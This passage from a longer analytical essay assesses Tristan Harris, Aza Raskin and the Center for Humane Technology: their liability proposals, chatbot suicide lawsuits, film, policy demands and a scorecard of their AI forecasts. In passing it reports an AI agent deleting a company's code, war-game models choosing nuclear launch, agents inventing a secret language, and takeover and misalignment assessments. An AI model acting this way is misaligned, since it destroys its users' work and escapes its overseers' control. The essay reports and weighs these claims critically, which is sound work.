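The competitive motive doesn't depend on any of these stories, and it explains a line he used in October 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he says the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outgrows the fear of losing to a rival. While a company or a country mainly fears its rival, it does better to race whatever the rival does. If it believes that the winner will lose control too, it has much less reason to race. An agreement requires that fear, but each side also needs some way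 to see that the other has stopped, because holding back protects nobody if the other side carries on.

### Liability and the chatbot lawsuits

CHT's policy work has been less dramatic than its co-founder's interviews. It mainly proposes that the law treat AI as a product, so that a company that designs one carelessly must pay for the harm, as a carmaker would. In CHT's April 2026 podcast episode, *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, policy analyst Pete Furlong applies this to chatbots implicated in suicides and to an AI agent that deleted a company's code. He argues that liability needs few detailed rules, which helps it appeal to both parties. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have sponsored a federal version called the AI LEAD Act.

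CHT also supported lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, formed an intimate relationship with one of its chatbots and took his own life. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot's words were protected speech that users had a right to hear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a verdict on the speech question or the product's safety. CHT also worked on the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

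Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, sees the speech defence as the start of legal personhood for AI, which would leave a victim suing the chatbot rather than its maker. That inference seems too strong, since American courts protect books and films as speech without treating them as persons. But her worry that the company would escape liability is sound, because a successful speech defence would shield it even without personhood.

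Liability suits these cases well because each involves a victim, a company and a design that the company could have changed. It is a poor remedy for loss of control, since a court can only award damages afterwards and no company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

### The film and the Human Movement

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The filmmaker Daniel Roher began it when he was about to become a father, and he interviewed the heads of AI companies, researchers and critics, including Harris and Raskin. Roher told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and struggled to compartmentalise what he had learned. Raskin praised the film for representing all sides strongly, though he is one of its subjects and so not a neutral reviewer. The film also helped Harris reach audiences who seldom share a source of news. He discussed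 AI that autumn on both Fox News Radio and the left-wing Democracy Now!

Harris wanted the film to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone sees the danger and knows that everyone else sees it too. He said the film left open how to avoid that danger. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) tried to answer that question with a report and a campaign, and its web page for the film's viewers, *The AI Doc*, directs them to both.

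Through the Human Movement campaign, Harris and Raskin asked supporters to question candidates in the 2026 midterms, keep calling politicians and take their money away from AI companies that behave badly. Harris cited the boycott of OpenAI that followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Downloads of Anthropic's app surged during the boycott. Such a boycott can reward a company for refusing a contract, but it also funds another competitor in the race Harris wants to slow.

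Harris defines the movement very broadly, counting everyone from employees who threaten to resign to people who hand in their phones at a dance party or turn their screens grey. In 2019 he had mocked grey screens as a remedy. He may now value them as a way to recruit people, but he hasn't explained how they lead to control over AI laboratories.

Raskin put more weight on this cultural side. He pictured a scale with trillions of dollars on one side and "all of humanity" on the other, and he counted an airline passenger who puts down a phone to smile at a baby as part of the movement. He reduced the choice for voters to "Are you pro human? Are you pro machine?" Harris turned to law sooner. He argued that only binding rules can get companies out of a race in which anyone who holds back loses. They differed in emphasis, since Raskin also mentioned unofficial talks between countries and Harris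 also talked about culture.

### What they ask for now

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT)'s *The AI Roadmap* sets out seven principles. The table pairs each with measures that CHT, its founders or its staff have named.

| Principle | Measures |
|---|---|
| Safe and transparent development | Safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers |
| A duty of care to the public | Product liability for AI companies |
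| Design for human well-being | Chatbots that don't imitate people, extra protection for children |
| Meaningful work and dignity | Taxes that favour employing people over replacing them, apprenticeships, retraining partly at AI companies' expense |
| Rights and freedom | Control over one's own data and likeness, laws against mass surveillance |
| Internationally agreed limits | Cooperation between governments to calm the race and secure adequate safeguards |
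| Balanced power | A public say in how companies build AI, and a wider share of its benefits |

Courts would enforce the duty of care. State and federal law would set the safety standards, and outsiders would check whether companies meet them, since companies "can't grade their own homework", as Carlton put it. Harris also wants licences for AI agents and a "No HAL 9000 law", named after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to open a door. The law would keep AI out of sensitive infrastructure unless somebody can verify that people can control it. This is his clearest domestic rule against loss of control. It would be strict in practice, because no existing test can verify such control, but it wouldn't apply to a dangerous system that a company kept in its own laboratory.

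Harris supports a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for the ban, which the Future of Life Institute published in full in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also signed, points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that this isn't a general pause, because companies could continue to build ordinary AI.

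He also wants an international agreement. He told Bartlett that the leading powers should negotiate to "pause, slow down, set red lines for getting to a controllable AI", so a pause is one possible term among several. His model for enforcement is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and then each regulated its own companies.

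CHT uses milder language than Harris does. Its summary of the principle on international limits mentions AI beyond human control but not a ban, a pause or a treaty. When the podcast's hosts asked Furlong and Carlton which change they would make first, Furlong chose clear lines of accountability and Carlton chose stronger rights and protections for people.

In March 2026 Harris and CHT endorsed a broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, names Harris among the individual supporters, and CHT's logo appears on the declaration's page with those of trade unions, religious groups and the campaign group Pause AI. The declaration's 33 principles include labels showing when people are talking to a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms.

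### China, enforcement and lost benefits

The usual objection is that China will build whatever AI the United States gives up. Harris replies that people agree to stop because the AI is uncontrollable, but then worry that China will build a controllable one. If nobody knows how to control it, he argues, China would be building the same danger, and he adds that the Communist Party values control above almost everything. As evidence that the two countries can agree, he cites the understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command, which he says Xi personally requested.

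The reply works for superintelligence if both governments believe that nobody can control it. It works less well for the systems that come before it, because an unreliable AI can still give an army or an intelligence service an advantage. A government that prizes control may also be confident that it can succeed where others failed. Carlton's answer on domestic rules is better. She said that most state bills deal with products such as chatbots, and asked how those help the United States compete with China.

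Bartlett raised climate change, where decades of warnings failed to outweigh the economic incentives. Harris prefers the ozone precedent, but industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and those chemicals were worth far less than what companies and governments expect from AI. Harris told TMZ that other countries could force the two powers to act. He may be right that an agreement is possible, but it would be harder to reach than his precedents suggest.

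Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected to the superintelligence statement because any real policy behind it "would not feel nice to sign". He thought preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with almost unchecked power, and he couldn't see how safety research would proceed if systems first had to be proved safe. The objection is particularly awkward for Harris because such a body would be close to the dystopia on one side of his narrow path.

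Mowshowitz collected several replies. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a statement of intent lets people find out how many others agree and then work out a plan. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute noted that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to enforce. The replies justify signing the statement but don't provide the plan, and nearly a year later enforcement was still the least developed part of Harris's programme. In polling on the declaration, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", but such broad agreement doesn't help much here because hardly any AI company would dispute that sentence.

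Harris still argues, as he did in 2023, that AI's dangers could undermine its benefits. He said on The Great Simplification that the benefits wouldn't prevent the dangers, since a cure for cancer wouldn't stop a rogue AI. This is true of a cure for cancer, but some benefits do reduce dangers. AI that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who repair the software. The benefits lost to a delay also depend on what is delayed. The ban Harris signed wouldn't affect medical AI that fell short of superintelligence, though a commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology since fire had ever met the ban's two conditions.

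Other critics have worried that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers made this case against the 2023 pause letter, pointing to exploited workers, synthetic media and concentrated power. Harris told Bartlett that nobody has to accept the "sci-fi level risks" to be very concerned about AI, and CHT's lawsuits and most of its seven principles deal with the kinds of harm these critics raised. The objection is therefore weaker against CHT than it was against the letter, and if anything, CHT's detailed proposals now neglect the danger Harris describes as the worst.

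## Which of their claims and predictions have held up?

Harris predicts where every technology will lead by looking at incentives. He told Steven Bartlett on The Diary Of A CEO that "if you know the incentives, you can actually know something about the future". By this reasoning, a company that earns more when people look at a screen for longer benefits when they are addicted or lonely, so society should expect more addiction and loneliness.

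Reasoning from incentives is a good way to predict which direction companies will push. It doesn't supply dates or quantities, though many of Harris and Raskin's claims include a date or a number. It also fails when the forecaster misreads the incentive, as Harris did when he trusted Google in 2013.

| Claim | What would count as success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harris foresaw social media's harms (2013) | The deck names the harms that later appeared | Partly |
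| "2024 will be the last human election" (March 2023) | Afterwards, the side with more computing power wins | Failed |
| All verification by voice or image breaks in 2023 | Institutions can no longer rely on either | Partly |
| AI scores about 100% on competition mathematics in 2023 | Near-perfect results by December 2023 | Failed, about a year early |
| Chatbot makers race to intimacy (2023) | Companies compete to be the user's closest relationship | Largely borne out |
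| Models have almost a nine-year-old's theory of mind (2023) | The result survives stricter tests | Failed |
| ChatGPT gave the public the ability to make nerve gas (2023) | Untrained people could do it with ChatGPT's help | Failed |
| "2 years before everything changes" (November 2025) | Undefined | Too vague |
| The job market may collapse by 2027 (February 2026) | Mass unemployment by then | Not yet due |
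| Humanity is halfway to an AI takeover (September 2026) | Undefined | Too vague |
| AI may run its own development in 3 to 12 months (October 2026) | People drop out of the work by October 2027 | Not yet due |

### What Harris foresaw in 2013

The Milken Institute credits Harris with "accurately" predicting the harms of social media in 2013. He goes further in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, saying that the incentives he and Raskin laid out that year predicted everything that has since come out about Meta. Harris wrote the 2013 slide deck alone, and it listed fewer harms than he does now. He warned of lost hours, late nights, compulsive checking, stress, weaker relationships and children who couldn't focus. His evidence about teenagers was that they sent 4,000 texts a month. He didn't mention depression, sexual exploitation, polarisation or elections.

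The deck holds up well on the harms it did cover. A judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe quoted Meta's internal research in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). According to a 2022 presentation, 7.4% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week did so at hours when most people would be losing sleep, and 18.3% showed signs of problematic use. A 2020 presentation had a diagram with arrows running from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". The diagram shows the problem Harris had described, that a company can't interrupt people less without giving up growth.

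### Did social media damage young people's mental health?

Harris told Bartlett that the algorithms behind social media feeds had created the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. Researchers still disagree about this, and the better studies mostly find small average effects.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran the largest experiment, published in 2025 as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They randomly chose some of about 35,000 adult participants and paid them to leave one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The experiment didn't include teenagers, though, or test what happens when the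 people around a user quit too.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided the second problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) by comparing American colleges that received Facebook early with those that received it later. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is some of the best evidence that social media causes harm, but it fits poorly with Harris's emphasis on ranking and infinite scroll. Facebook added its News Feed only as the rollout to colleges was ending, so most of the effect probably came from something else, such as students comparing themselves with classmates.

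Studies that follow teenagers over time have produced conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children and found that those who increased their social media use tended to have slightly more symptoms of depression a year later, while symptoms didn't predict later use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester (2025) followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms. Neither study rules out serious harm to a minority, which a small average effect can hide, but they make it hard to blame social media for most of the decline in young people's mental health.

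The expert evidence in New Mexico was far more dramatic. Zachary Ward, a health scientist, testified that 26% of the state's young people with symptoms of depression wouldn't have them if it weren't for social media. He based this on a 2023 state survey and the medical literature, and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. Such estimates treat a difference between groups as an effect. If heavy users are 36% more likely than lighter users to be depressed, for example, 26% of their cases (0.36 divided by 1.36) wouldn't have occurred at the lighter users' rate. Social media caused those extra cases only if nothing else explains the difference, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether unhappiness leads teenagers to scroll more.

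### The trials of 2026

New Mexico sued Meta for misleading people about the safety of its platforms and for creating a public nuisance. A jury heard the first claim from February to March 2026. In *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, Lee (2026) reported the verdict as a finding that Meta harms children's mental health. But the $375 million penalty was based on how many under-18s used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away had they known. The judge told jurors to work out that number, and they settled on 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each.

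The judge, who decided the nuisance claim alone, did rule on mental health, finding in August that Meta's platforms were "a cause of and substantial contributing factor to" the state's youth mental health crisis. Under New Mexico law, a cause need not be the only or main one, as long as it is a significant link to the harm. Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish causation. The judge thought their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including what teachers and doctors had seen. He added that even without Ward's percentages, features built to hold attention at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. Harris also reasons from the design to the harm. Such reasoning can be enough for a court, which has to decide the case in front of it, but it doesn't settle the dispute among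 researchers over how large the effect is.

Raskin testified before the jury on 26 February. Swift (2026), in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey*, reported that Raskin said he couldn't stop using his own invention, although he mostly avoided the word "addiction". The state had called him as a fact witness, so he could speak only about his own experience, and by his account Meta's lawyers objected whenever he turned to the effects of incentives. They also pointed out that someone else had published a blog post about infinite scroll a couple of months before he invented it. Raskin said he was glad to lose some of the guilt. His testimony is good evidence that infinite scroll removes the cues that prompt people to stop, but it isn't evidence about whether teenagers became depressed.

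After the jury's verdict, Raskin said that the fine alone wouldn't matter much and that the real test was whether the court would force Meta to change its products. He suggested making pages load a fraction of a second more slowly for as long as Meta behaved badly, and Harris hoped for an end to autoplaying videos. They got little of what they wanted. The court ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly for treatment, and to keep or add protections for minors, such as blocking messages from adults they aren't connected with. It largely adopted Meta's own proposals for addressing compulsive use. The judge left infinite scroll and autoplay alone because he thought such features needed industry-wide rules, and that an order against one company could cripple its ability to compete and might violate free-speech law.

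In a separate case in Los Angeles, brought by a young woman who said Meta's and Google's products had worsened her mental health, a jury found the companies negligent for failing to warn users about addictive design. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial*, reported that Meta pointed to abuse at home, which shows how hard it is to isolate a single cause of one person's problems. Meta received a much larger penalty in October, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), but that case was about privacy and provides no evidence about mental health.

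### The forecasts of "The AI Dilemma"

Raskin said that after the "last human election", human candidates would be only figureheads and "whoever has the greater compute power will win". He expected campaigns to use AI to write messages and test them on the whole population, and to run bots that would befriend voters for years to persuade them.

AI mattered little in the 2024 elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result in the United States, although it warned that there was little data on voters' behaviour. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and judged that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. But the claim is about elections after 2024, and one counterexample would disprove it. In New York's 2025 mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo had wealthy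 backers and AI-generated advertisements but lost to Zohran Mamdani. Researchers have had only a month to study the midterms of November 2026. But Harris and Raskin urged supporters to question candidates during that campaign, which would have been pointless if computing power decided the winner.

Raskin was closer to the truth about persuasion. In an experiment before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had people discuss the candidates with a chatbot. The version that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the usual effect of a television advertisement. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that a model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed it than on its size. With the right training, a small free model could match a leading one,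 so the advantage doesn't simply go to whoever has the most computing power.

Harris and Raskin were right that a voice would stop being proof of identity, but they exaggerated the point. They said that three seconds of audio were enough to copy a voice, and that all checks based on voice or image would stop working in 2023. Sarah Barrington and colleagues (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. Harris told Bartlett that a friend's mother had rung him because her daughter had apparently called in tears to say that a kidnapper was holding her. He tracked the daughter down and found that the call was a scam. But people and institutions have been slow to stop relying on voices. In July 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI was still expressing alarm that some banks let customers move large sums on the basis of a voiceprint.

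Their mathematical example was a contest in which forecasters predicted how well AI would score on a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 52% after four years, but AI passed 50% in less than one. Raskin then said AI would probably reach expert level, about 100%, during 2023. The best published result that year was about 84%, from a version of GPT-4 that could run code to check its work. OpenAI's o1 reached nearly 95% in September 2024. Raskin was about a year too early, but he was much closer than the forecasters on the pace of progress. AI has since moved far beyond competition problems.

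Their best forecast is the race to intimacy among chatbots. When few companies sold artificial friends, Raskin said the winner would be whichever chatbot held a person's "primary intimate relationship". In November 2026, 404 Media reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may also be more likely to seek out an AI friend. The New Mexico judgment orders Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexual exchanges with minors.

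The forecast is partly overstated. About 93% of the young people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong friendship in person, so for most of them AI hasn't become the primary relationship. AI companies also compete for more than intimacy with users. Much of the industry is competing to sell AI for work, and OpenAI's own 2025 analysis found that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned personal reflection and relationships.

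### Nine-year-olds and nerve gas

Raskin said that GPT's theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes, had reached the level of a seven-year-old by January 2022 and almost that of a nine-year-old by November. These figures match a paper that Michal Kosinski of Stanford had posted in February 2023. Kosinski gave models the kind of stories psychologists use with children, in which a character holds a false belief. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what someone who reads the label will think is inside. The November model solved 93% of the tasks.

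Within weeks Tomer Ullman of Harvard made the bag transparent, and the model still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Kosinski later made his test much harder by requiring models to also solve matched versions of each task in which the character's belief was true. In the results he published in 2024, the same November model solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, a later model, did show the ability, solving 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. Raskin had reported the first paper accurately, but he presented a result about a month old as settled fact.

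Harris's claim about chemistry was worse. He said that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that ChatGPT had therefore given more than 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-shop supplies. He named no source, but his description best fits a paper by Kevin Jablonka and colleagues from that February, which found that GPT-3 could match or beat specialised software at predicting the properties of molecules when data were scarce. The researchers had given GPT-3 extra training for each task, so it hadn't taught itself and wasn't the product the public was using. Predicting a molecule's properties also doesn't provide the materials, equipment and practical skill needed to make a weapon.

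Later tests give more support to Harris's worry that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons than to his 2023 claim that it already could. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found that teams planning a simulated biological attack did no better with the chatbots of the time than with the internet alone. By May 2025, however, developers had begun to treat such help as a serious possibility. Anthropic tightened its safeguards that month because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted such a weapon.

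### The deadlines of 2025 and 2026

Headline writers supplied much of the precision in the recent forecasts. Bartlett's episode is titled "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes", which uses only the earliest date in the range Harris cited. When Bartlett asked about artificial general intelligence, Harris said it wasn't clear how long it would take, and that most people in the industry expected it in "between the next two and ten years at the latest".

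*AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Harris at length but includes no prediction from him of a collapse, or a date for one. Harris compares AI to "a flood of millions of new digital immigrants" who work for less than the minimum wage. This describes an incentive to replace people, and it will be hard to check without a date or a number.

The article's evidence is real but weaker than it looks. It cites a Stanford study for a 13% fall in jobs for early-career workers. The study, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found a relative fall of that size among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while overall employment kept growing. The article also cites about 55,000 layoffs linked to AI in 2025, which is under 5% of the 1.2 million job cuts that American employers announced that year. These figures show pressure on some young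 workers, which is far short of a collapse in employment. But they predate the more capable AI agents of 2026, so they can't rule out a collapse.

"Halfway" comes from the headline and video title of TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Warns Humanity Is Halfway to Full Takeover* (2026). The article doesn't quote Harris using the word, and nobody has defined what it means here. It reports that he pointed to about 1,200 AI agents that had organised themselves and created a secret language, and to simulated war games in which AI repeatedly chose to launch nuclear weapons. Those simulations are a good reason to keep AI away from launch decisions. But they only show what a model does when given the choice, and TMZ had asked him whether AI could break into a real weapons system.

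METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a more careful assessment in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, which is hard to reconcile with a half-completed takeover. But its main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

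Harris's latest forecast is therefore the most important one to follow. ChinaTechNews.com's *Listen* (2026) quotes an interview recorded in October, in which he said that people at the AI laboratories believe AI could take over its own development "anywhere from 3 to 12 months from now". He was relaying their opinion, as he did in 2023, and insiders who talk to him may be more worried than their colleagues. But this forecast has a deadline and a fairly clear test. If it comes true, the limited capability that METR found reassuring may not last long.
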